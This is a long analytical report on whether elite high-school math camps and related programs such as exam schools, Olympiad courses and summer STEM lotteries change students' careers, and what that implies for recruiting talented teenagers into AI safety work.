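PROMYS's alumni figures probably overstate how mathematical its high-school students were, for two reasons. First, the 2,094 alumni include counselors, and a counselor who first came to PROMYS as an undergraduate was probably already studying mathematics. Second, the 50 percent reported to have doctorates probably includes people still working on one, or leaves out recent classes. About 58 new people have joined each summer on average, or roughly 580 from 2015 to 2024, and few of the students among them can have finished a doctorate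 yet. For half of all alumni to have one, about 70 percent of those who came before 2015 would need one, which would mean nearly everyone who went to graduate school had completed a doctorate. PROMYS does include doctoral students in the figures for its separate program for teachers.

Even with a generous allowance for both, PROMYS alumni enter mathematics and computing at very high rates.

### Famous names from Ross and RSI

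Ross has run for almost 70 years, but the alumni section of its website has "News and Comments" and "Ross Anecdotes" rather than statistics. Shapiro writes that reports from alumni "verify the value of this sort of training". Ohio State University says that the alumni include some of the world's brightest stars in science, mathematics, business and the arts, but doesn't give their number or the total number of alumni. Gloria Woods, who helped run the program for years, wrote a doctoral dissertation about it in 1981, but it was about how Ross taught rather than what alumni went on to do.

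RSI has more than 3,000 alumni. The Center for Excellence in Education's *Alumni Honors* says that they "regularly attend the nation's top-tier universities" and singles out the mathematician Terence Tao, who attended in 1989. The center's anniversary booklet features Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who attended in 1999, and Ben Silbermann, a co-founder of Pinterest. Even a list of 30 people this remarkable would cover only 1 percent of the alumni.

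The few numbers that RSI provides cover small or self-selected groups. Of the 2023 class members who joined a video call the next spring, 12 were going to Harvard, 7 to Stanford and 5 to MIT. This doesn't show where the others went, and people with good news may have been more likely to join. Five members of the same class won awards at the 2024 International Science and Engineering Fair, the largest science contest for high-school students, according to the Center for Excellence in Education (2024). In the early 2000s, MIT News reported that RSI students took two to four of the top ten places at that fair each year. That is an impressive share, but it measures success in the year after the camp, not in later careers.

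### Why none of these figures shows a program effect

All these figures describe people the camps admitted, so they reflect both selection and any effect of the programs. Selection at Ross and PROMYS especially favors people likely to pursue careers in mathematics, because applicants work on math problems at home. Someone who has spent weeks of free evenings on number theory is likely to major in mathematics whether or not the camp admits them.

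RSI selects for achievement even more directly. Its committee considers applicants' research experience and honors in mathematics and science, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *CEE's Research Science Institute Underway* (2022). Tao won an IMO gold medal the year before he attended. The program is slightly more likely to have contributed to alumni's science-fair prizes, since a month with a professional mentor could well improve a student's next project.

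Two groups of talented students who did not attend PROMYS have earned doctorates at about the same rate as its alumni. In SMPY's most select cohort, whose members were all about 18 or older when PROMYS opened, 53 percent had doctorates by about age 50. Among IMO contestants from 1981 to 2000, 22 percent earned a doctorate in mathematics, a slightly smaller share than among PROMYS alumni. Neither group is a proper control. SMPY selected its students at age 12, partly for verbal ability, and gave them its own support, while many IMO contestants came from countries where a doctorate was harder to get.

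The comparison with the IMO could favor PROMYS. Its alumni have won only 29 IMO medals, so nearly all of them did less well in contests than the people they are matching. Six weeks of proofs may draw students into mathematics who would otherwise have done something else. But a take-home problem set may also be better than a timed contest at finding people who want to be mathematicians, and PROMYS's count includes counselors, which would raise its figure.

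The counselor ladder makes the programs' effects harder to measure, because students are selected again every summer. If people who came three times were twice as likely to become professors as people who came once, the extra summers might have helped them, but returning students are also the ones who did best and most wanted to do more.

Ross could make better comparisons than any of these. For every applicant it accepted in 2023, it rejected five or six who had completed the same application, and those it nearly accepted would be a much fairer comparison group than the general public. It could also compare students who attended just before and just after the camp shrank from eight weeks to six in 2012. A change in Ohio State's academic calendar forced the cut, so it had nothing to do with the students, who are now around 30. If the earlier classes have done no better, the last two weeks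 probably added little, although with classes this small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

### The case for community and the habit of research

The organizers emphasize careers less than what students gain from one another and from hard problems. Stevens says that PROMYS students are usually accustomed to being the best in the room. At the camp they meet others as quick as they are and work on problems that nobody finishes in an evening. Lim says it is "really energizing to have the community around you". DiGennaro recommends RSI for its graduate-level research and the "camaraderie" of other talented students.

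A camp could plausibly help pupils persist with mathematics. A pupil who has never failed at it may take the first failure, perhaps in college, as proof of having reached a limit, while one who has already spent a week stuck on a problem and then solved it has reason to keep going. Friends made at camp matter too, because a teenager whose classmates find mathematics odd may drop it for something more sociable.

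Tommy Vitolo, a Massachusetts state legislator who attended PROMYS in 1994, says, "I certainly don't remember much of the math," but he considers the summer fundamentally important to his education. Another former student says PROMYS was the first time he had felt like a true mathematician. The program chose these remarks for its website, and people who had a dull or miserable summer are less likely to send in a quotation. The remarks can show what some students valued, but not how many of them would have done something different without the program.

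The friendships seem to last. Fifteen members of RSI's 1989 class joined a video reunion 35 years later, and ten from 1994 did so after 30 years, according to the Center for Excellence in Education. Financial firms also take an interest in these alumni. Jane Street, Two Sigma and Citadel helped sponsor the center's 40th-anniversary weekend in 2023. If AI safety organizations recruit from the same network, they will be competing with employers who can pay much more.

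PROMYS itself is the clearest sign that a camp changed what someone did. Stevens might well have become a mathematician without Ross, but he probably wouldn't have built a close copy of a camp he had never attended. Another Ross alumnus, Max Warshauer, had started a camp in Texas in 1988. Ross took three decades to produce these two American successors, which is slow for anyone worried about AI. PROMYS has since led to sister programs in Britain, India and Italy. When the American Mathematical Society gave Stevens a prize for his programs in 2026, he told Rich Barlow, in *Round of Applause*, that Ross's example had guided him in all of that work.

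## Whether programs add anything beyond selecting well

Alumni records from Ross, PROMYS and RSI do not show what the camps themselves added. For several other programs, researchers have found or created comparison groups of equally promising teenagers who did not take part. Some of these programs changed where pupils went to college or how well they solved problems, while others had no detectable effect.

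### Finding a fair comparison group

Even rejected applicants can be a misleading comparison, because the camp usually had a reason to reject them. Suppose a camp scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 70. Each score band below contains the same number of applicants, and the organizers later find out who earned a doctorate.

| Application score | Admitted | Later earned a doctorate |
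|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | No | 24% |
| 60–69 | No | 34% |
| 70–79 | Yes | 46% |
| 80–89 | Yes | 56% |

On average, 51 percent of the admitted applicants earned doctorates, compared with 29 percent of the rejected ones, but the camp appears to explain only 2 points of that 22-point gap. The rate rises by 10 points both between the two rejected score bands and between the two admitted ones, where the camp cannot be the reason. Across the admission cutoff, from applicants who scored in the 60s to those who scored in the 70s, it rises by 12 points. A higher score would account for 10 of those, leaving 2 for the camp.

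Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. With enough applicants, they can narrow the comparison to a single point on either side of the cutoff. The test of IMO medals used this approach, and a better medal had no detectable effect on later careers in mathematics. But the result applies only to people near the cutoff. An applicant who scored 98 might gain far more from the camp, or nothing because she already has a university professor to talk to.

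A lottery avoids this problem. If the organizers draw names from a pool of qualified applicants, the winners and losers will on average be equally able, rich and ambitious, and alike in traits that nobody recorded. Researchers usually compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who did not attend, because people who turn down a place may differ from those who accept. This slightly understates the effect of attending.

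### Summer science programs at an elite university

*Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2024) reports on a lottery for places in three summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). An unnamed elite technical university in the northeastern United States ran the programs for high-school students from groups underrepresented in those fields. The researchers call their results the first randomized evidence on whether such programs affect college enrollment and degrees. The *Journal of Human Resources* published the study in April 2026.

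The lottery took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and covered 2,084 students, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. All were about to start their last year of high school. They had nearly perfect grades, and their average score on standardized math tests was two standard deviations above the national mean, or around the 98th percentile. About 35 percent were Black, 43 percent were Hispanic, and a quarter had no parent who had attended a four-year college.

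Students in the six-week program lived on campus, took mathematics, physics, life sciences and humanities, and got advice on applying to college. The one-week program offered a single engineering course and a shorter version of the rest. The online program lasted six months and included a five-day campus visit. The main results come from university and national records of college enrollment and graduation, so they do not depend on students answering a survey.

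| Outcome | No program | Change with online program | Change with one-week program | Change with six-week program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | +4 points | +6 to 8 points | +15 to 17 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77% | +4 points | +9 points | +2 points (not statistically significant) |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | +3 points (not statistically significant) | +12 points | +12 points |

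All three programs also increased the share of students who enrolled at elite colleges, by 9 percentage points for the online program and 13 to 16 points for the other two. Without a program, 43 percent of students earned a degree from an elite college within six years. The programs raised that share by roughly 10 to 15 points.

The results for elite colleges are more reliable than those for STEM degrees because of how the lottery worked. The university wanted all its highest-ranked applicants to get something, so in 2015 and 2016 it gave each of them a place in one of the three programs. Lower-ranked applicants got either the online program or nothing. To compare six weeks on campus with no program, the researchers had to combine two comparisons: six weeks against the online program among higher-ranked applicants, and the online program against nothing among lower-ranked applicants. This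 is reasonable if the online program helped both groups about equally.

The researchers checked their results by re-running the lottery 1,000 times on a computer. The effect on STEM degrees was distinguishable from chance only when the two comparisons were combined. The online program's effect on elite enrollment was distinguishable from chance on its own.

Most of the gain in graduation seems to have come from attending better colleges. Cohodes and colleagues predicted the gain from only the graduation rates of the colleges where students first enrolled. For graduation within four years, the prediction was close to the actual gain. For graduation within six years, it was almost exactly right for the online program, too low for the one-week program and about twice the actual gain for the six-week program. STEM degrees rose by more than would be expected from the change in colleges alone,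 so the programs may also have helped students stick with difficult majors.

The programs did not do this by making students more interested in science. Right after the summer, 93 percent of students planned to major in a STEM field, whether or not they had won a place. The programs also did little for students' mathematics. Winners did slightly better on a calculus question that autumn, but the difference could have been chance. These findings are weaker evidence than the college records because they come from surveys completed by 85 to 90 percent of the winners but only 65 percent of the losers.

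The biggest change was in where students applied. Of the students without a program, 32 percent applied to the host university, compared with 78 percent of those who won a place in the six-week program. The university admitted about 19 percent of applicants from the first group and 47 percent from the second. The program may have taught students to write better applications, or its name may have impressed the admissions office.

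This effect may not carry over to Ross or PROMYS, where many pupils would surely apply to famous universities without any advice. The benefit to science as a whole is also limited, because when a summer program helps a student win a place at an elite college, another applicant usually loses one, and that applicant might have become a scientist too. Cohodes told the University of Michigan that improving access is "not a zero-sum game", because less selective colleges could also give science students better support (Ford School of Public Policy's *'From STEM to earn'* (2026)). That is possible, but the trial did not test it.

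The study's estimate that the programs raised earnings by 3 to 15 percent also needs care, because the researchers did not observe the students' actual pay. They assumed that the students would earn as much as earlier graduates with the same major from the same college.

The six-week program cost about $15,000 per student in 2015, and the one-week program about $2,000. If each produced 12 more STEM degrees per 100 students, an extra degree cost about $125,000 in the six-week program and $17,000 in the one-week program. The estimates are too imprecise to show that one week works as well as six, but they don't support the idea that a camp has to be long to affect a student's education. The university has since closed the one-week program.

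### An online course for Olympiad pupils

Most of the students in that lottery were strong but not exceptional by the standards of mathematics contests. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) studied students much more like those Ross and PROMYS admit. National Olympiad organizations in 44 countries, mostly developing ones, nominated students, typically from the top 20 in their national contests. The 620 participants were 16 and a half on average, and 23 percent were girls.

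The researchers sorted pupils into groups of four with similar scores on an entrance test. They randomly assigned two pupils in each group to an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, run by Art of Problem Solving, a company that has taught most of the recent members of the US IMO team. The course had a 90-minute live class each week, homework and individual comments on written solutions. The other two pupils got the course's textbook and a study plan. The trial therefore measured what teaching adds to a good textbook and a study plan, and the effect of the course compared with nothing might well be larger.

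About 20 weeks after the start, everyone could sit an exam written by an outside mathematician. The top third won $500 each. Pupils with a place in the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher, which would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 56th percentile.

Participation varied widely around the average. About half of the pupils who won a place did a week's work or less, and only 15 percent kept going for all 18 weeks. This dropout rate is surprisingly high for teenagers who had competed in mathematics for nearly five years on average and were offered a free course and a cash prize.

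Agarwal and Gaule estimate that pupils who stayed fully engaged gained 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 75th percentile. They based this figure on the effect of winning a place rather than on a comparison of hard workers with dropouts, since the hard workers would probably have done better anyway. Winning a place raised the average time pupils spent active in the course by about one month and the average score by about 0.16 standard deviations. If the whole gain came from that extra month, each month added about 0.16 standard deviations, and a course of a little over four months added about 0.66.

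The calculation assumes that a place did nothing for pupils who never handed in work, which is plausible, and that every month adds the same amount, which is less certain. It does not show what would happen if someone persuaded the dropouts to stay, because the pupils who kept going may have been the ones the course suited best.

The missing exams are another weakness. About 40 percent of participants did not sit the exam, and the researchers gave them zeros. Pupils in both groups skipped it at about the same rate, so the zeros do not obviously favor the course. The gain was still statistically significant when the researchers instead assumed that absentees would have scored at the middle of the comparison group. It narrowly lost significance only when they assumed that absentees would have scored at the 75th percentile, which is too generous because the absentees had done worse on the entrance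 test and had studied less.

Agarwal and Gaule could not tell in advance who would persist, since everything they knew about the pupils accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in engagement. Pupils with higher entrance scores stayed active somewhat longer, and girls were active for about two weeks less than boys. Age, English, contest experience and family background made no clear difference. The researchers suggest giving many pupils a first chance and then investing more in those who use it.

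The course did not make pupils more likely to reach the IMO. Among the 39 trial participants who went on to the next IMO, those who had won a place in the course scored 2.8 points more on the combinatorics problems than the others, who averaged about 6. They did no better on the other problems. The combinatorics result is encouraging because nobody connected with the trial wrote those problems, but 39 people is a very small sample.

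Contestants with higher IMO scores more often earn mathematics doctorates, but that pattern reflects everything that makes one contestant stronger than another. A point gained from 18 weeks of coaching in one topic may predict a doctorate much less well.

Agarwal and Gaule co-founded the nonprofit that ran the trial, so they had an interest in its success. But they registered the trial publicly in advance, and they emphasized that half of the pupils gave up, which people promoting a program would be unlikely to do.

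### A three-day math camp in Italy

*Mathematics Camps* (Aparicio Fenoll, Coda-Moscarola and Zaccagni, 2020) describes the nearest thing to a lottery for a math camp. Each year, about 1,500 high-school students spend three days in the mountains near Turin solving unfamiliar problems in teams of six. In 2019 the topics included algorithms, infinity and non-Euclidean geometry. Teachers normally send roughly the best two students in each class. For the trial, they named one more, and the researchers randomly chose one nominee per class to stay behind.

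A week after the camp, both groups answered five problems. The campers scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, with the clearest gains on two logic puzzles that needed no particular formula. But the test was too easy for this group. Students who had stayed behind averaged 4.4 out of 5, so many had little or no room to show improvement. The analysis also includes only 65 percent of the campers and 59 percent of the others, because the rest had incomplete answers.

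The camp had no clear effect on whether students planned to take a STEM degree. It raised the share of the youngest students who planned to go to university by 11 percentage points, but the working paper found no clear effect in the older grades. The published version, *Mathematics camps* (Aparicio, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni, 2021), concludes more generally that the camp made students more willing to go to university. Plans that 14-year-olds report a week after an enjoyable trip may not last until they apply.

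### Exam schools and gifted classes

Selective schools give pupils years of advanced teaching among able classmates. If those things matter most, the schools should have much larger effects than a camp. Their alumni are also more distinguished than any camp's. Boston and New York each have a few public schools that choose pupils mainly by an entrance exam. Former pupils of these schools include 11 Nobel laureates and five signers of the Declaration of Independence, according to *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Pathak, 2011).

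In Boston, applicants who enrolled at an exam school later scored nearly a standard deviation higher in mathematics than applicants who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, race and family income. When they also adjusted for entrance exam scores, about two-thirds of the gap disappeared. When they compared applicants just above each school's cut-off with those just below it, they found little or no gap.

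Pupils just above the cut-off for a Boston exam school had stronger classmates than pupils just below it, by about half a standard deviation on earlier tests. At the O'Bryant school, the easiest of the three exam schools to enter, pupils just above the cut-off also spent about two more years in exam schools. But pupils just above the cut-offs mostly did no better on later state tests than those just below. Tenth-grade English was an exception, and Black and Hispanic pupils in particular seemed to gain in that subject.

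The researchers also found little effect for most pupils on the SAT and on Advanced Placement exams, which cover college-level material and so might show learning at Boston Latin School that state tests are too easy to measure. Applicants near a cut-off who had been among the top quarter on earlier state tests gained no more than the rest, which suggests that the small effect isn't due to barely admitted pupils struggling to keep up.

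Applicants who narrowly missed Boston Latin School, the most selective of the three exam schools, almost always got a place at one of the other two. Comparing applicants just above and below its cut-off therefore shows what Boston Latin adds over another exam school, not over an ordinary school. At O'Bryant's cut-off, the comparison is between an exam school and ordinary schools, and there was no broad gain there either.

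Dobbie and Fryer, in *Exam High Schools and Academic Achievement*, studied longer-term outcomes at three New York schools. Pupils just above the admission cutoff took harder courses and were more likely to earn an advanced diploma than those just below it. But admission had little effect on their SAT scores or on whether they enrolled in or graduated from college.

Results from other countries vary. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues cite cut-off studies that found sizable gains in Romania and in Trinidad and Tobago, and modest ones at most in Britain. *Long-Run Effects of Selective Schools on Educational and Labor Market Outcomes* (Kanninen, Kortelainen and Tervonen, 2023) found no improvement in final exam scores in Finland. *Marginal Admission to Elite High Schools* (Cabrera-Hernández, Dustan and colleagues, 2026) compared applicants who barely got into elite public high schools in Mexico City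 with those who barely missed. Five and ten years later, those who got in were less likely to have a formal private-sector job, and earned less if they had one. The gaps closed by 15 years. The pupils who got in had started work later, so a study that ended at ten years would have concluded that the schools did harm.

Studies of gifted classes within ordinary American schools have mostly found results similar to Boston's. In their review, Aparicio Fenoll and colleagues cite two cut-off studies that found little or no effect on pupils who barely qualified. A third, in Wake County, North Carolina, found that a faster mathematics track did not significantly raise test scores and lowered girls' grades in middle school.

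In Card and Giuliano's 2014 study, gifted classes had no measurable effect on children who had qualified by a high IQ, but children who had missed the IQ threshold and got in because of their good schoolwork gained a good deal. So the pupils who look most gifted on a test are not always the ones a program helps most. In the newer Florida study, college enrollment rose among disadvantaged boys, which shows that a gifted program can matter a great deal for some of the pupils who barely qualify.

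### Grade skipping and extra science

Stanley believed in acceleration, and SMPY has tried to find out whether it worked. Pupils were not randomly assigned to skip a grade, so the researchers had to compare those who skipped with similar pupils who had not. In *When Less Is More* (2013), Park, Lubinski and Benbow matched 363 SMPY participants who had skipped at least one grade with 657 who had not. All were in the top 1 percent in mathematics, and the matched groups were alike in the other characteristics SMPY had recorded.

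The grade skippers were more likely to earn advanced STEM degrees and publish STEM research. They also did both at a younger age, and their work had more citations by age 50. The pattern was consistent among men but weaker among women, who more often took degrees in medicine or law.

Some of the advantage of skipping a grade is almost automatic, because a pupil who finishes school a year early can finish a doctorate a year early and has an extra year in which to publish. That is a real benefit, and it costs a school nothing. It is harder to say whether acceleration made people better scientists. Stanley had found that principals could be hostile to acceleration, so the families who secured it were probably unusually determined. If SMPY did not record determination, the researchers could not match pupils on it, and it might explain both the skipped grade and the later papers.

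The same difficulty is worse in SMPY's research on enrichment. Wai, Lubinski and colleagues (2010) followed 1,467 people who had scored at least 500 on SAT-Math at 13. They added up the advanced classes, science contests, research projects and similar opportunities each person had taken up before college, and called the total a "dose". Twenty-five years later, those with higher doses more often had STEM doctorates, publications and patents.

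The pupils in the study largely chose their own science courses and activities. A 15-year-old who loves chemistry enters the science fair, takes the college course and asks to help in a laboratory, and would be more likely than her classmates to become a chemist even if none of it taught her anything. The study is therefore good evidence that a pupil's choices by the end of high school help to predict a career in science, but weak evidence that adding another summer camp would change that career.

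SMPY's evidence on harm is more reassuring. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) found no relationship between how much participants had been accelerated and their well-being at about 50, although many parents and teachers fear that acceleration leaves children lonely or unhappy. Happier children may have been more willing to skip a grade, which could hide some harm, but if acceleration often did lasting damage, some sign of it should have appeared.

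### Why the results differ

None of these lottery or cut-off studies involved Ross, PROMYS or the Research Science Institute. How far their results apply to such camps depends on why programs worked in some places and not others.

How much a program adds depends largely on what its students would have done otherwise. In Boston, many students who were not admitted to one exam school went to another. In the Olympiad trial, the comparison group had a textbook that covered the whole course. Some students who lost the lottery for the science programs found another summer program. A camp is likely to add less in a city full of mathematics clubs than in a place with none.

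Poorer or more isolated pupils do not always gain more. The Florida results suggest that they do, but students from better-off families gained more from the summer science programs. In the Olympiad trial, the estimated gain was 0.27 standard deviations for pupils in capital cities and 0.05 for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had hoped to find the opposite. Pupils may need a teacher, a friend or some money to use an opportunity, in which case a program that supplies only the opportunity will help those who already have the rest.

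The effect of prior skill also varied between programs. The online course helped pupils with high entrance scores more, while the Italian camp helped those with lower grades more. This may be because the course relied on a lot of earlier training, whereas the camp covered topics that were new to nearly everyone.

A program's length explains surprisingly little of its measured gain, though the gains are not really comparable. Three days in the mountains and 18 weeks online produced almost the same gain in standard deviations, and several years at an exam school produced roughly none. But the Italian students took an easy test a week later, while the Olympiad pupils took a hard one at the end of a long course. A standard deviation also depends on how much the people in a group differ, so it can represent very different amounts of mathematics in different groups.

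Effort seems to matter more than program length, and residential camps have an advantage in getting students to work. Half of the Olympiad pupils drifted away from the online course, which was easy to quit. At Ross, a student who loses interest is still in a dormitory full of people doing number theory, with a counselor waiting for his solutions. If the gains in the online trial came from sustained work, a camp that gets nearly everyone to work for six weeks could have a larger average effect on skill. This is a guess, but the evidence for it is better than anything in the camps' alumni records.

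The choice of which outcome to measure matters most for the argument about AI safety. The summer science programs hardly changed what students knew, but they changed where students went to college and probably what they graduated in. Someone who tested only the students' calculus would have concluded that the programs failed. The Olympiad trial measured mathematics but has not yet reported what its pupils went on to study.

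No lottery study has yet followed its participants long enough to count how many became researchers. The students who entered the lottery for the science programs are now in their late twenties, so within a few years Cohodes and her colleagues could find out how many have doctorates.

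## Which fields talented people enter, and whether a program can change that

The online Olympiad course made able teenagers better at mathematics, but AI safety recruitment mostly needs to move such teenagers into another field. How hard that is depends on which fields they would enter without recruitment and how settled their plans already are at 16.

### Where Olympiad medalists end up

The most complete records cover IMO medalists. For *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret (2024) searched the internet for all 2,785 people who won a medal between 1986 and 2005, and found a current occupation for 84 percent of them. Of these, 1,080 were academics, 788 of them in mathematics departments. Among the others whose work Yuret could identify, more than half had computing jobs and nearly a quarter worked in economics, business or finance. Google employed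 91 medalists, more than the next four companies combined.

In 2026 Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, attempted a much larger count, covering about 18,000 medalists in mathematics, informatics and physics from the past 25 years. His figures in the table come from *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Yuret's figures have been converted into shares of everyone traced.

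| | Yuret | Das |
|---|---|---|
| Medalists sought | 2,785 | about 18,000 |
| Traced | 84% | about 50% |
| Academia | 46% | 36% |
| Software and technology | at least 27% | 22% |
| Finance (Yuret includes economics and business) | about 13% | 12% |
| Founded a company | – | 5% |

Both counts probably put academia too high, because professors are easier to find online than, say, village schoolteachers. If none of the people Yuret failed to trace are academics, the true share is 39 percent. Das failed to trace a larger share, half of his group. The researcher Kareem Carr pointed out that the half Das did trace are likely to be the more successful half, and Das said that he had trouble tracing Chinese names. A user of the Chinese site Zhihu supplied some of the missing data by looking up the 43 people on China's IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Of these, 39 had gone on to doctoral study. Twenty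 worked in academia, 7 at quantitative trading funds and 5 at technology companies.

The share of medalists who go into industry may be growing. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, an article in the newsletter xquant, found that 75 to 95 percent of gold medalists from the late 1990s did doctorates, compared with 60 to 80 percent of those from the early 2010s. The article's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance have become more attractive, though doctoral places may also have become harder to win. The data did not support another explanation, that more foreign medalists now go to the United States for their first degree and so no longer need a doctorate to get there. Medalists who took first degrees in the United States were as likely as the others to do a doctorate.

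Trading firms court these people before they graduate. Citadel sponsors the IMO and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, and XTX Markets has sponsored Olympiad students, according to eFinancialCareers. An xquant reader who had competed in three international contests reported owning eight Jane Street T-shirts and said the firms tell contestants to apply once they reach college. This attention may be recent or uneven. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure*, one gold medalist wrote that in 20 years nobody had phoned or emailed them with a project that needed mathematical talent.

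The firms' spending on early exposure shows that they believe it works, but is poor evidence that it does. They also pay extremely well, so a contestant who joins Jane Street may have come for the salary and would have found the firm without early exposure.

Lubinski and Benbow do not think society loses when a mathematically gifted person leaves science, because law, medicine and business also need able people. An AI safety recruiter has to disagree at least in part, because there is little reason to spend money on moving people between fields if they would do about as much good in either. Even if AI safety work is worth much more, the gain from recruiting someone is only how much more good they do there than they would have done otherwise, perhaps in medical research.

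### How settled the choice is at 16

Several kinds of evidence suggest that students' career interests have already begun to form by the time they attend a camp. SMPY found that interests and values measured at 13 helped to predict what people studied and did decades later. UNSW's *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians* (2022), a research brief based on interviews with 15 former IMO contestants, reports that many of them thought of their career decision as "natural". Few seem to have agonized over it, but people tend to describe past decisions this way, so the interviews are weak evidence that nothing could have changed those decisions.

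The most successful contestants may be the hardest to move out of academia. *Young Math Talents in the U.S.* (Lyu, 2025) found that nearly half of award winners in the US national math Olympiad earned doctorates in mathematics or related fields such as physics, computer science and economics. Gold medalists were significantly more likely than those who received honorable mentions to earn these doctorates and to stay in academia.

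Medalists of similar ability make very different choices in different countries. In Yuret's data, fewer than 40 percent of medalists from Belgium, Brazil, India and Thailand took a first degree in mathematics, compared with more than 85 percent of those from Romania, Hungary, Britain, Russia, Ukraine and Germany. According to an acquaintance of xquant's author, many South Korean medalists used to become doctors, and students there are only now hearing that trading firms hire mathematicians. In the Zhihu count, every Chinese team member who joined a trading fund had done a doctorate first, while Americans who left academia went straight from college. Teenagers in these countries are unlikely to be born with such different interests, so pay, university admissions and what older contestants did must explain much of the variation.

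*Career Paths of European Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026) compared each medalist from the girls' contest with matched male IMO participants. The girls were less likely to major in mathematics or finish a doctorate. When the comparison included only girls who had also competed at the IMO, these differences were no longer statistically significant. These girls may have been more like the boys to begin with, or there may have been too few of them to detect a difference.

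Many people also switch fields well after their teens. Going by the proportions Yuret reports, about 1,180 of the medalists have doctorates in mathematics, but only 788 medalists work in mathematics departments. So roughly a third of the people who trained for years as research mathematicians now do something else.

These findings can be reconciled because SMPY's questionnaires predict broad areas, such as whether someone will go into the sciences or the humanities. They weren't designed to predict whether a mathematician will end up in number theory, cryptography or machine learning. AI safety research is close to the interests of a teenager who already likes mathematics and programming, so the stability of interests is only weak evidence against such a move. It would be a bigger change for a teenager who loves history, unless she went into AI policy.

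### Children who grow up among inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that exposure changes what people work on. It linked patent and tax records for 1.2 million American inventors to show where they grew up and what their parents earned. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Large gaps remained between children with equal math scores early in school, so early skill could not explain all of the difference.

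Areas with many inventors might also have better schools or more ambitious parents. To separate these from exposure, Bell and colleagues studied families who moved. Suppose two families move to the same inventive city, one when their child is 5 and the other when their child is 15. Both families chose the city, but the first child spends ten more years there. If children who arrive younger become inventors more often, and the timing of a move is unrelated to a child's talent or ambition, the extra years in the city are the likely cause. The researchers found that children who moved to such areas when young were more likely to become inventors.

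Children who grew up around inventors in one class of technology were more likely to patent in that class specifically. Among adults living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Differences between local employers cannot explain this, because both groups lived in the same city. Girls were more likely to go on to invent in a field if they had grown up near women who invented in it, but growing up near male inventors in that field made no such difference.

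Bell and colleagues think role models or personal networks are more likely than general education to explain why Minneapolis produces so many inventors of medical devices. Good schools might produce more inventors of every kind, but it is hard to see why they would favor medical devices. This is encouraging for people who run camps, because they can introduce pupils to people who do a particular kind of work.

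The study design does not show how long the exposure has to last. A six-week camp is just over 1 percent of ten years in a city, and a two-week camp is about 0.4 percent. If the effect builds up evenly over time, a camp would have very little effect. If it comes mainly from learning that a job exists and that someone like you does it, an afternoon might produce part of it. Exposure at camp is also unusually concentrated, since campers eat every meal with the staff, while a child in Minneapolis may seldom talk to the engineer next door.

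The children in the study were also younger than most campers, and most had no special talent for mathematics. Many had probably never met an inventor before the move. A 16-year-old who has trained for the Olympiad may already know several mathematicians and a few programmers, so one more introduction could matter less, unless it is to a field she has never heard of. The researchers measured whether people took up inventing, not whether anyone gave up another field that was also recruiting them.

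The summer science programs that admitted students by lottery are closer to a camp in length, but nearly all of those students already planned on STEM degrees, so any gain in STEM degrees came from keeping people in a field they had chosen. No lottery study has measured whether a program can draw people into a field they had not planned to enter, which is what AI safety recruiters want.

Individual cases show that larger changes can happen. Agarwal and Gaule describe Maryam Mirzakhani, who preferred literature and debate as a middle-school pupil in Tehran and reportedly tore up a mathematics exam after a poor score. Iran then opened training camps and a university workshop for gifted pupils. She won IMO gold medals in 1994 and 1995, and in 2014 became the first woman to receive the Fields Medal. The training seems to have changed both her skill and her field. But it lasted for years, and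 pupils who attended the same workshop and returned to literature don't get written about, so her case doesn't show how often such training changes a pupil's field.

A camp can also influence its pupils through what they admire in one another. Evan Chen, who coaches American Olympiad contestants, described this at MOP, the camp that trains the national team. Chen (2016) wrote that until about 2010, alumni treated mathematical research as the "right and virtuous path" and spoke of those who went into software or finance as defectors. He disliked this attitude because people used it to belittle contestants who did not become researchers. Many of those alumni went into software and finance anyway, but such pressure could change a pupil's choice of career without changing what the pupil knows.

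Chen (2024), in *Where do all the smart, curious, earnest kids go these days?*, complains that young people no longer feel allowed to work on what excites them, and instead feel obliged to do whatever is considered most important. Recruiters could create a similar norm around AI safety, which could also discourage teenagers from pursuing work that excites them. If SMPY's researchers are right that people leave fields they do not enjoy, a teenager who takes up AI safety out of duty may not stay long.

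### Whether the shift goes the intended way

A camp that persuades mathematically able teenagers to think about AI may lead some of them to work on making it more powerful. Companies that build advanced AI recruit from the same pool. Agarwal and colleagues name three Olympiad participants on OpenAI's founding team: Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman. Das counted 38 medalists at OpenAI, which made it the fifth-largest employer of medalists, and 15 at Anthropic. Neither figure separates safety staff from other employees.

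The companies also use medalists for smaller tasks. In a later post in the series, xquant collected job advertisements that offered medalists up to $65 an hour to write proofs for training AI models. OpenAI had former medalists grade its model's answers to the 2025 IMO problems.

Some people move from mathematics to AI without any camp. Jacob Tsimerman won two IMO gold medals, the second with a perfect score, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). He announced that he was joining OpenAI on the day he received the Fields Medal in July 2026. He had come to think that within a few years people would not be able to compete with AI at the kind of problem-solving he does best. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that competition mathematics had taught him the skill that mattered most to him, sticking with a problem. That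 skill is equally useful for building powerful models and for making them safe.

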